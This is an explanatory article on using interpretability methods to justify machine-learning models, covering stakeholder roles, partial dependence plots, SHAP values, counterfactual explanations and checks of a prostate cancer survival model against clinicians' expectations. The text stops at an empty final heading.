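# Using interpretability to justify a model: checks against expert knowledge, explanations for stakeholders, and audits

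## What does it mean to justify a model by interpreting it?

A machine-learning model is a rule for making predictions that a computer has worked out from examples. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will fail to repay starts with records of its old loans. Each record contains facts about the borrower, called features, such as income, age and existing debts. It also contains the outcome, which is whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit those outcomes. The trained model is a mathematical function that takes a new applicant's features and returns a number, such as an 8% risk of default.

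Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs, and the word also covers the methods for understanding this. Some people use these methods to learn about borrowers, diseases or crops. Others use them to judge, from what the model does, whether anyone should rely on it.

### Why good test accuracy leaves doubts

Developers usually judge a model by testing it on records held back from training. A high score is good evidence, but only about cases like those in the records. The lecture slides *Interpretation Goals* quote the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time. Each box held a single class, and the bubbles that formed in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well. Then a saliency map, an image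 that marks which regions drive a prediction, showed that it was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Test photographs from the same sessions would have had the same bubbles, so testing on them could hardly have exposed the fault. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a pattern like this, which predicts well in the training data but is not what the developers meant the model to learn.

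Average accuracy can also hide higher error rates for some groups. A loan model might be right 95% of the time overall but much less often for the self-employed. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Interpretable machine learning*, and add that nobody should trust an interpretation of a model if the model changes dramatically when it is retrained on slightly less data.

The bank wants to predict defaults, but it also wants to obey discrimination law and be able to answer to an ombudsman, and the test doesn't cover those goals. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) credits early work by Lipton and Doshi-Velez and Kim with the idea that the need for interpretability comes mainly from this mismatch between a model's formal definition and its effects in the real world.

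Not every model necessarily needs an explanation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that machine learning grew up on low-stakes problems such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a mistake does little harm, whereas in a high-stakes decision even one false positive may be unacceptable. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey of medical uses, argues that a model can have the qualities people want from it without being explainable, and that the benefits of explanations "still need to be proven in practice".

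### Improving, justifying, discovering

Justifying a model is one of several reasons to interpret it, and authors group these reasons differently. The survey *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018) gave four, which the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists as explaining to justify, to control, to improve and to discover. "Control" here means debugging and finding flaws. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability* counts control as part of improvement, which leaves three goals: improve the model, justify the model and its predictions, and discover insights.

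Molnar's own entry in a competition to forecast water supply used interpretation for both improvement and justification. An analysis of feature importance ranked snow in the surrounding mountains highest, so Molnar looked for better snow data, which improved the forecasts. For justification, the competition required reports that explained the forecasts to hydrologists and officials. An unusually low forecast would oblige an official to issue drought plans and change water allocations, and the official may well want to know why it is low before acting. Molnar's example of discovery is a study of almonds, in which Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict orchard yields and then extracted from it how fertiliser affects the predicted yield. Because their subject was the orchard, this was scientific inference, which means drawing conclusions about the world by analysing a model.

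To justify a model is to give a particular person or body reasons for using it or for accepting one of its predictions. Justification differs from the other goals because it is addressed to someone who has doubts. Molnar didn't have to convince anyone that snow mattered, since the next test score would show whether the new data helped. The official reading the report, however, has to make a decision using a number that may be wrong.

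Justifying a model overlaps with improving it. *Interpretation Goals* groups auditing with debugging, under improvement, and pairs justification with fairness. The same finding can serve either purpose. A developer who discovers the bubbles would take new photographs, while a customer would reject the classifier.

According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023), justifying a model does not require explaining its components or algorithms, only how its inputs connect to its outputs: why this case got this result, which features decided it, and how large a change would have altered it. That seems right for most audiences. The review also describes the aim as making the model's decisions more credible and gaining trust, which is riskier, because if trust were the whole aim, a convincing false explanation would do as well as a true one. The distinction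 between an explanation's faithfulness, how accurately it describes what the model does, and its plausibility, how convincing a reader finds it, therefore matters throughout the subject. A justification is worth very little if it could never count against the model. The explanation is useful to Molnar's official because it might conflict with what hydrologists know, in which case the official can question the forecast and investigate.

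Explaining a prediction is also different from giving a good reason for it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start from the philosophical account of knowledge as justified true belief, in which a justification answers "Why do you believe X?" They note that such an answer describes only what the belief depends on. Someone might believe a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. A bank's loan model could also depend on star signs, and an accurate explanation would report this without making it a sound basis for lending. Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, opposes the view, defended by Zerilli and by Baum and colleagues, that explanation methods show a model's reasons for its classifications. Whoever is right, the bank still has to compare what the model depends on with something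 outside the model: the judgement of credit experts, the law, or the purpose of the loan scheme.

### Who has the doubts

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. They distinguish six roles that people or organisations can have in relation to a machine-learning system. In one of their scenarios, a lender uses a model to estimate an applicant's risk of default. The table is based on the parties in that scenario and gives one doubt that each might have. It uses Molnar's word "auditors" for those whom Tomsett and colleagues call examiners.

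| Role | In the loan case | A doubt about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Creators build the system | The lender's developers, or an outside firm | Has it learned who repays, or some accident of our old records? |
| Operators enter data and receive outputs | Customer-facing staff | Have I entered the right information for this applicant? |
| Executors make decisions informed by the outputs | Senior staff who set the lending rules | Is a high risk score a good enough ground for refusal? |
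| Decision subjects live with the decision | The applicant | Did they refuse me over something I can contest or change? |
| Auditors examine the system | Financial regulators, an ombudsman | Does it disadvantage a group that the law protects? |
| Data subjects supplied the training data | Earlier applicants | What is my old loan record doing to other people? |

One person can hold several roles at once. A driver who follows a route-planning app is its operator, executor and decision subject. People can also disagree about who holds a role. For a system that advises on medical treatment, Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves whether the executor was the doctor, who acts on the advice and answers for it, or the patient, who has the final say.

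The parties also want different things. An applicant wants to know what behaviour lowers the risk score, but the lender may fear that applicants who know this will game the system. Data subjects never see the outputs, so an explanation of a single prediction doesn't help them. They need openness about the data and how the model works. Auditors often review decisions long after they were made, so the lender must either have stored each decision with its explanation or be able to regenerate exactly the explanation it would have given at the time, which could be very expensive if the model updates continuously.

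*A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) provides evidence of what applicants want. Participants in the study wanted explanations so that they could catch errors, such as wrong data behind a poor credit score, and expose discrimination in hiring. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one of them said. Another thought it frustrating to have a low credit score and no way to learn how to improve it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts such concerns with those of system builders, who ask whether the system works as intended and conforms to equality law.

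*Beyond Expertise and Roles* argues that classifying stakeholders by role is too coarse and static, and that it conflates what people know with what they need. An auditor with little training in machine learning may want the same case-by-case detail as the engineer who debugs the model. The table is therefore more useful for identifying whom to ask than for deciding what to tell them.

Whoever an explanation is for has to be able to understand it. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021) treats human understanding as the means by which explanations give stakeholders anything they want, whereas other work had counted it as one benefit among several. On that view, even a perfectly faithful explanation does not justify a model to an applicant who cannot follow it.

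### Four tools

Suppose the lender scores applicants with the formula f = 10 + 2a − 3b, where a is the number of years in the present job, b is the number of open debts, and a higher score is better. Each year adds two points and each debt takes off three. This is an inherently interpretable model, which means it is simple enough to understand by reading it. The opposite is a black box, a model whose calculations are too complicated for a person to follow or whose owner keeps them secret. To explain a black box, people have to rely on post hoc explanations, which they compute after training.

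Researchers disagree about whether a high-stakes decision should ever rest on a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining such models is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that developers should build interpretable models in the first place. Murdoch and colleagues see a trade-off, because restricting a model's form makes it easier to describe correctly but can reduce predictive accuracy when the underlying relationship is complex, as in image analysis. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* expresses doubt that a high-stakes decision ever really requires a black box, and criticizes most practitioners for not even attempting an interpretable model. The disagreement is partly empirical, so a lender can test it on its own records by training both kinds of model and comparing them.

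The **partial dependence plot** is a post hoc explanation of a model's general behaviour. It is a curve of the model's average prediction as one feature takes each of its values in turn while the others stay as they are. To find the height of the curve at "five years in the job", an analyst takes every applicant in the data, overwrites the years with five, leaves the debts alone, runs the model on all these altered applicants and averages the results. In symbols, with n applicants and cᵢ for everything else about applicant i:

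PD(v) = (1/n) × [f(v, c₁) + f(v, c₂) + … + f(v, cₙ)]

If applicants have two debts on average, the lender's formula gives PD(v) = 10 + 2v − 6 = 4 + 2v, a straight line that rises two points a year. For a black box, the curve can take any shape. In Molnar's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a model of daily bicycle rentals predicts demand that rises with temperature up to about 20 °C, levels off, and dips slightly near 30 °C. But overwriting one feature can create cases that hardly exist. In a model that uses height and weight, the average for a height of two metres may include people who weigh under 50 kilograms.

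A **SHAP value** is a feature's share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing up the difference from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had devised it to split a payout among cooperating players. For a linear formula like the lender's, if the features vary independently, the share is the feature's weight times its distance from its mean.

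With means of a = 3 and b = 2, the average prediction is 10 + 6 − 6 = 10, which equals the constant in the formula only because the other two terms cancel. An applicant with four years in the job and one debt scores 10 + 8 − 3 = 15. The years contribute 2 × (4 − 3) = +2 and the debts contribute −3 × (1 − 2) = +3, which add up to the five-point difference from the average prediction. The debts contribute positively, even though debt lowers the score, because this applicant has fewer than average.

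Most models are not linear, and the general rule has to cope with features that interact. It starts from the average prediction and reveals the applicant's features one at a time, crediting each feature with the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known. The credit can depend on the order, so the rule averages over all possible orders. Suppose the model were f = a × b, with the same independent features, the same means and the same applicant. The average prediction is 6 and the applicant's is 4. Revealing the years first takes the expected prediction from 6 to 8, and the debts then take it down to 4. Revealing the debts first takes it from 6 to 3, and the years then bring it up to 4. The years therefore get +2 in one order and +1 in the other, an average of +1.5. The debts get −4 and −3, an average of −3.5. The shares add up to −2, as they must. For p features the formula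 is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is feature i's share, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division meets three conditions: the shares and the average add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so software nearly always approximates the shares. The person receiving the explanation gets a short list of amounts. For example, Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* explains a predicted apartment price of €300,000, against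 an average of €310,000, as +€30,000 for a nearby park, +€10,000 for the floor area, nothing for being on the second floor and −€50,000 for a ban on cats. These amounts explain why the prediction differs from the average, but do not show what would happen if a feature changed.

A **counterfactual explanation** describes a case similar to the original for which the model gives a different decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant whom a lender refuses on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted on £45,000. They propose that such explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. The lender can provide them without disclosing how the model works inside.

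Suppose the lender with the simple formula requires a score of 12. An applicant with three years in the job and two debts scores 10 and is refused. One more year would have raised the score to 12, and one fewer debt would have raised it to 13. Which of these cases is closer to the applicant's own depends on how someone chooses to weigh a year against a debt. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure of distance open and suggest that several diverse counterfactuals that take into account what the applicant can change will often be more informative than the single nearest one. A counterfactual describes the current model and may not hold for the lender's next one.

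### Three tasks

In practice, justifying a model involves three tasks. The first is to check the model against expert knowledge. A credit analyst who expects risk to fall as income rises can look at the partial dependence plot for income to see whether predicted risk falls too. If it rises instead, that is a reason to investigate. This check relies on domain knowledge, meaning what specialists believe about how the features relate to the outcome, and those beliefs can be wrong.

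Another way to justify a model is to explain it, or one of its predictions, to the people who operate it, act on it or are affected by its decisions. Which tool to use depends on what they doubt. The senior staff who set the lending rules may want the curve for all applicants, while an applicant the bank has just turned down will probably get more from a counterfactual.

The remaining task is the audit, which checks a model against a standard set in advance, such as known facts, a law or a stated purpose. Molnar gives the example of a company seeking approval for a medical device that contains a machine-learning model. The company has to show that the device is safe and effective and that the model works as intended. The regulator reviews this evidence and can refuse approval.

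## How does justifying a model differ from learning about the world from it?

A regulator reviewing a medical device knows in advance what the device must do and checks whether the model inside does it. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on data from almond orchards and hoped to learn from it how fertiliser affects yield. They had no standard for that effect to check the model against.

In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, König, Molnar and a colleague (2024) call the regulator's aim model audit and the orchard researchers' aim scientific inference, and argue that interpretability researchers repeatedly confuse the two. They use "audit" broadly, to include debugging, checks against legal and ethical norms, and comparisons with background knowledge, such as that a prediction should only rise as a certain feature increases. Most of the work of justifying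 a model is audit in this sense.

The paper's 2022 preprint describes the contrast as one of attitude. The auditor is sceptical and checks the model against facts or norms, so on the points she checks she already knows what it ought to do. The scientist trusts the model and hopes to learn something from it that training has captured and she doesn't yet know.

Justifying a model and learning about the world from it can involve questions that sound the same. Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, imagines a model that predicts strokes. A physician who disagrees with one of its predictions wants to know which features drove that prediction. A scientist wants to know which features predict strokes, in the hope of finding an unknown risk factor. Both might ask "Which features matter?", but the physician is asking about the model, so the question has a correct answer even if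 the model is badly wrong about strokes.

Researchers have complained for years that interpretation methods give counterintuitive results, and have proposed rival definitions of the same quantities. Freiesleben and colleagues believe these controversies come from an unclear goal. They add that methods estimating the same quantity must converge given enough data, so two methods can disagree meaningfully only if they are used to answer different questions. A long-running dispute about SHAP values is a good test of this diagnosis because a small example can reproduce it.

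### One prediction, two sets of SHAP values

The loan examples so far assumed that the features vary independently. Suppose instead that two features, a and b, have a correlation of 0.8, so cases with a high a usually have a high b. Both are standard normal (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The model's formula is f = 2a, so it doesn't use b. For a case where a = b = 1, the prediction is 2. The average prediction is 0, so the SHAP values of a and b must add up to the difference, 2.

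The rule reveals the features one at a time, so it needs an expected prediction for the case where only b is known. There are two ways to calculate that prediction.

The interventional method sets b to 1 and lets a vary over its whole range, as if b carried no information about a. The average of a is still 0, so the expected prediction is 2 × 0 = 0. The conditional method considers only cases in which b really is 1. For standard normal features with a correlation of 0.8, the average of a in those cases is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the expected prediction is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

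| Features revealed | Expected prediction, interventional | Expected prediction, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| a = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b = 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

In the interventional column, if *a* comes first, the expected prediction rises from 0 to 2 and stays there when *b* is added. If *b* comes first, the expected prediction stays at 0 until *a* is added, then rises to 2. In both orders *a* gets 2 and *b* gets 0, so the averages are *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.

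In the conditional column, revealing a first still credits 2 to a and 0 to b. But if b is revealed first, it raises the expected prediction from 0 to 1.6, and a adds only the remaining 0.4. Averaging each feature's contributions over the two orders gives conditional SHAP values of **a = 1.2** (from 2 and 0.4) and **b = 0.8** (from 0 and 1.6), although b does not occur in the formula.

Partial dependence plots split in the same way. The ordinary plot of b averages over all cases after setting b to v, whereas the conditional partial dependence plot averages only over cases in which b really equals v:

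- Ordinary: PD(v) = E[2a] = 0, a flat line with slope 0.
- Conditional: E[2a | b = v] = 2 × 0.8v = 1.6v, a line with slope 1.6.

For a itself, both plots have a slope of 2.

Specialists disagree about which SHAP values are correct. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional version treats association as causation, and they recommend the interventional version for almost all uses. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur and can give implausibly large shares to highly correlated features. In their original method, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally but in practice approximated them with the interventional calculation, as *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek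 and colleagues, 2020) points out.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither interventional nor conditional values are right in general. Interventional values are true to the model because a feature gets credit only if the model uses it, while conditional values are true to the data because they reflect what can be inferred about the prediction from each feature, given how the features occur together.

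Suppose the correlation is exactly 1, so that a and b are always equal, and compare f = 2a with a second model, g = 2b. The two models give the same output on every real case. At a = b = 1, the interventional values for a and b are 2 and 0 under f but 0 and 2 under g. An engineer needs to know this before changing the software that supplies b. The conditional values are 1 and 1 for both models, which suits a scientist, who has no reason to care which of the two interchangeable features training happened to select.

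Chen and colleagues tested the two versions on one problem of each kind. For the first, they trained a model on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another, and tracked the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value equals how far the output moves when the feature is set to its mean. Still, the result shows that an applicant would do worse with the other ranking, which can lead them to change features the model doesn't use. The test doesn't show whether applicants who made the suggested changes would become more likely to repay, which is a question about borrowers rather than the model.

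The scientific problem used gene activity measured in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, picked at random from 1,000, plus noise, so that they would know which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only one of a group of correlated features. Conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values at every position in the ranking, and both did better than chance. When the Lasso drops a true gene in favour of a correlated neighbour, the true gene's interventional value is zero, but its conditional value still gives it part of the credit.

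But conditional values also give credit to neighbours that have no effect on the response. If a were the only cause of the response in the small example, b would still get 0.8. This error is tolerable when choosing genes for the laboratory to test, but not when claiming to know what causes the response.

Conditional values are also harder to compute, because they require an estimate of how all the features depend on each other. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names this requirement as their disadvantage. In the small example, the dependence was a single known number. For the gene data, Chen and colleagues needed six hours of computing on a laptop and had to assume that the features were normally distributed. They got similar results in seconds by training an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, and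 computing interventional values for it. So a scientist can sometimes get an answer that is true to the data by changing the model instead of the explanation.

### When the unused feature is a protected trait

Now let a be an applicant's years in their present job and b their age, both standardised. Suppose the law protects people from age discrimination. The lender's model is still f = 2a, and a higher score is better.

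The interventional value for age is 0, so the lender can truthfully tell an auditor that the model does not use age. The conditional value is 0.8. Applicants one standard deviation older than average score 1.6 points above the average applicant, and those one standard deviation younger score 1.6 points below, because younger people have had less time to build up years in a job. The interventional value is relevant to a rule against using age, but a rule against putting an age group at an unjustified disadvantage concerns the 1.6-point differences in score.

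Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Interventional SHAP values gave body mass index no credit for the predictions. Conditional SHAP values gave it some, and including it reduced the credit given to the other features, although the model had not changed. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values to detect when a model depends implicitly on a sensitive feature its developers excluded, though they note that ordinary correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for the excluded one. An auditor who only wants to know whether scores differ by age could compare the average scores of age groups.

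The conditional value would not be enough by itself, because a model that used only age, with the formula f = (4/3)b, would also give age a conditional value of 0.8 in this case. Only the interventional value distinguishes a lender who scores people on their age from one who scores them on something correlated with age. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask for both. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines them in one explanation, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares them in a check for equal treatment on four prediction tasks from US census data.

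Auditors and scientists can each have reason to use both interventional and conditional methods. An auditor needs the conditional answer whenever the standard concerns how a model's scores turn out for real people. A scientist may also want the ordinary partial dependence plot, which is interventional. Freiesleben and colleagues note that this plot shows a causal effect in the world under strict conditions. The model must predict the average outcome as well as possible, and the other features must account for whatever influences both the feature in question and the outcome, without being effects of that feature themselves. Scientists cannot confirm the condition about the other features from the usual kind of data, so they have to assume it.

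### Unrealistic inputs and single parts

Interventional methods run the model on unrealistic cases, which can help an auditor. Compare f = 2a with a third model, h = a + b, at the original correlation of 0.8. Their predictions on real cases correlate at about 0.95, so an auditor could look at many records without being sure which model she had. One artificial case with a = 2 and b = −2 distinguishes them, since f returns 4 and h returns 0. Such a case would practically never occur naturally, because the gap between a and b is more than six times its standard deviation. But a clerk could type it in by mistake, or an applicant could fake it, and the auditor may have to know what the model would do.

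A scientist learns nothing from that case. The training data contained nothing like it, so the output reflects how the formula happens to extend beyond the data.

Freiesleben and colleagues use records of pupils in Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20, to illustrate how a scientist might learn about the world from a model. A linear model that predicts the maths grade from the Portuguese grade has a weight of 0.77, which means that one more point in Portuguese goes with about three quarters of a point more in maths. A neural network that uses all the features predicts much better, with a mean squared error of 8.9 against 16.0, but its individual weights can't be read this way because whether a given weight raises or lowers the prediction depends on all the others.

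To find out what maths grade goes with each Portuguese grade, they average the network's predictions over pupils who have that Portuguese grade, which is the conditional partial dependence plot. The result describes pupils as well as the network, for a reason they spell out. A model trained to minimise squared error approximates the average outcome for each combination of features, m(X) = E[Y | X]. If Xₚ is the Portuguese grade, then averaging over the other features as they really occur at that grade gives

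E[ m(X) | Xₚ ] = E[ Y | Xₚ ],

the average maths grade of pupils with that Portuguese grade. Had they averaged over impossible pupils, the equation would not hold. Few pupils had very low or very high grades, so they added copies of the records with the Portuguese grade shifted by up to three points, on the grounds that pupils have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. Maths grades turned out to rise with Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17. Outside that range the uncertainty was too large to say much, and most of it came from the model.

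This is an association, so it does not show that tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths. Freiesleben and colleagues also concede that one could estimate the same curve directly from the data, without a model, and that early comparisons suggest direct methods may be better for some standard tasks. Using a model makes most sense for someone who already has a good one, or who can get access to a model but not its data.

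Analyzing the parts inside a model is also more useful to auditors than to scientists who want to learn about the world. Freiesleben and colleagues show images that strongly activate one unit of an image-recognition network: cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. An auditor can study how altering such a unit changes the predictions, and may find a fault that way. But Freiesleben and colleagues consider the analysis of single parts "a hopeless enterprise" as a basis for conclusions about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, reach a similar conclusion about newer work that traces whole circuits in a network. They write that a circuit is more informative than a list of important features, but that the information is about the network rather than the world.

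### Trust has to come from somewhere

A scientist who trusts a model needs grounds for that trust. Freiesleben and colleagues regard a careful audit as a prerequisite for trustworthy inference, and in the preprint they ask for several rounds of auditing and improvement before anyone draws scientific conclusions.

Oh and Jin give the example of DeGrave and colleagues, who trained networks to detect a viral infection in chest X-rays. Saliency maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. A scientist who skipped the audit would have had an accurate explanation of a model that predicted well, but a worthless finding about the disease. The maps highlighted the markers in the same way as signs of disease in the lungs, so telling them apart required knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from.

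Oh and Jin argue that better models and better explanations would not remove this need. Two models can make identical predictions on every possible input but calculate them through different internal steps. Accuracy cannot show which model matches how the disease works, and an accurate explanation of either describes only that model. This is compatible with the Portuguese example, because Oh and Jin object to claims about causes and mechanisms, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues claim only an association.

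Scientists who learn from a model rely on audits of it, and audits often rely on existing science, so there is a risk of circular reasoning. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) lists two opportunities for explanations in research: they can reassure users by agreeing with expert understanding, and they can reveal unnoticed mechanisms. The same curve cannot do both. Suppose agronomists train twenty models of almond yield and discard every one in which predicted yield fails to rise with nitrogen. Any model they keep will show yield rising with nitrogen whether or not nitrogen helps almonds, so its curve is no evidence that it does. If they had to discard eighteen accurate models, that is evidence against the effect.

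Building a theory into a model's training has the same effect as selecting for it afterwards. Freiesleben and colleagues mention methods that force a model's predictions to rise with a feature, or that penalise the model during training for departing from a known property. These can be sensible ways to get a better model. But as Oh and Jin argue about causal assumptions, whatever structure such a model displays was assumed rather than discovered by explaining the model.

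The explanation method can also make the reasoning circular. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) asks how people who judge explanations by their own intuition could detect a model that relies on knowledge humans don't yet have. Conversely, *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that people may adjust their beliefs to fit incorrect explanations, creating an error that reinforces itself.

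The agronomists can still learn from the model they audited, but not about the claim they used to approve it. If they required the curve to rise and left its shape open, the dose at which it levels off can still be a finding. If they had imposed no condition, even a rising curve would have given their theory some support, because the curve could have come out differently. Before looking at any explanation, they should write down which beliefs a model has to satisfy.

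Such a finding still needs to be tested, since there is no existing standard to check it against. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, list checking a model against prior knowledge separately from discovery, and warn that many methods return a result whether or not there is anything to find. For example, an algorithm told to sort patients into five groups will always produce five groups. Allen and colleagues recommend repeatedly splitting the data at random and checking each time whether the finding reappears and whether it predicts anything in the held-out records. Even a finding that reappears every time can come from a model of the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, so the agronomists would eventually have to vary the nitrogen in a real orchard.

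## How is a model checked against what experts know?

The agronomists were advised to write down what a model has to satisfy before looking at any explanation, and the same advice applies to every check against expert knowledge. Someone who has already seen a curve can usually find a reason why it makes sense. For example, a doctor might insist beforehand that survival can only fall from one cancer stage to the next. After seeing a curve in which predicted survival rises, the same doctor may recall that patients at the later stage often get more aggressive treatment, and accept the curve.

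The people running the check first ask experts what they expect of the model, a step researchers call elicitation. They then turn each answer into a property that a computer can test, and test whether the model has it. If it doesn't, they look for the cause and then correct the model or reject it. Occasionally they drop the expectation instead, because the experts were wrong.

### Turning an opinion into a test

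Many expectations about a model take one of the forms in this table, where f(v, c) is the model's prediction when the feature in question has the value v and the rest of the case is c.

| Expectation | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | A patient with a very high tumour marker does worse than the same patient with a low one | The average of f(high, c) is below the average of f(low, c) |
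| Monotonicity | Each step up in cancer stage lowers survival or leaves it unchanged | f(v′, c) ≤ f(v, c) for every case whenever v′ is above v |
| Irrelevance | A patient's record number has no bearing on survival | f(v′, c) = f(v, c) for every case and any two values |
| Region of an image | Only the lungs matter for diagnosing pneumonia | Changing the image outside the lungs leaves the prediction unchanged |

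Monotonicity is a much stricter requirement than direction. A curve that falls from 80% to 50% but rises by three points partway has the right direction but isn't monotone. In most trained models, even a feature that experts consider irrelevant will have some effect on the output, so the tester has to decide beforehand how large a change to tolerate.

The wording of the question to the experts matters too. A clinician asked whether older patients survive less often will probably answer about the older patients seen in the clinic, many of whom have other illnesses. An ordinary partial dependence plot shows how the model's prediction changes when age changes and the other illnesses stay the same. To match the plot, the question has to be about two patients who differ only in age. Otherwise the model may fail the check only because the clinician's answer and the plot describe different comparisons.

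### Nine expectations about prostate cancer

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, followed this procedure with a model that predicts whether a man with prostate cancer will be alive ten years after his first treatment. They used the records of 85,432 patients from a national US cancer database, all diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 and treated with surgery or radiation. About three quarters were alive after ten years. The model used 23 features, including age, tumour stage, insurance and the median income of the patient's area.

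Vallon and colleagues sent a survey to five clinicians. For each feature it asked what an increase would do to the probability of survival if all the other features stayed the same. The researchers picked out the features for which a majority agreed that the effect always went one way, and discussed these further with their main clinical collaborator. They ended up with nine features, all of which they expected to lower survival steadily:

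- age at diagnosis
- a score for other illnesses
- the T, N and M stages, which describe the original tumour, its spread to lymph nodes and its spread to distant organs
- the overall stage group
- the highest level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein measured in the blood, before treatment
- the primary and secondary Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look

They could have searched the medical literature instead, but thought this would take too long and would miss the large amount of clinical experience that never gets written down. The survey was quicker, but a majority of five people can be as few as three.

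They then trained a model on 68,345 of the patients with XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. For each feature, they drew a partial dependence plot from the 17,087 patients they had held back. In the curves for T stage, PSA and the secondary Gleason pattern, predicted survival went up and down where it should only have fallen. This happened even where the training data were plentiful, so a shortage of patients can't be the whole explanation. In another example, Vallon and colleagues compared an XGBoost model with a neural network trained on the same data. Neither model's curve for cancer stage followed the expected pattern, and the two curves had quite different shapes.

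None of this was visible in the test score. The first model's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.77. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, a bump in the model's curve for one feature can leave the AUC almost unchanged.

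The calculation changes the T stage but not the overall stage, so the curves are partly based on patients who could not exist, such as men whose tumour has grown into neighbouring organs but whose overall stage is still II. A bump in the curve for T stage may partly reflect the model's predictions for these impossible patients. The bump could still be a problem, but it is weaker evidence that the model is wrong about real patients.

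### What an average can hide

A partial dependence plot can also miss violations, because it is an average over patients. Suppose a model's predicted survival falls with stage for half the patients and rises equally for the other half:

| Stage | First half of the patients | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The plot is a flat line at 70%, as if the model ignored stage, although stage affects every single prediction.

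A clinician who expected a decline would at least wonder about a flat line. A violation that affects only a minority of patients is harder to notice. If predicted survival falls by ten points for three quarters of the patients and rises by ten points for the rest, the average changes by 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 10 = −5 points. The plot then slopes down as expected, so the model passes the check even though its predictions rise for a quarter of the patients.

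To fix this, the analyst can draw a separate curve for each patient before averaging. For patient i, the analyst keeps everything else fixed at cᵢ and plots f(v, cᵢ) for each value v. This is usually called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, and the partial dependence plot is the average of all the ICE curves. In the example, a plot of the ICE curves would clearly show half sloping down and half sloping up.

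Nobody can inspect 17,087 curves by eye, but a computer can count how many ever rise by more than a tolerated amount. The analyst can then check what those patients have in common. A shared treatment, for example, would be a clue to the cause. Individual curves still include impossible patients, because they are made by the same method of overwriting one feature.

Vallon and colleagues checked only the averaged curves. The violations they found are real properties of the model, because an average can't rise unless some of the individual curves rise. But when a feature's averaged curve fell steadily, predicted survival may still have risen for some patients.

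### Building the expectation into the model

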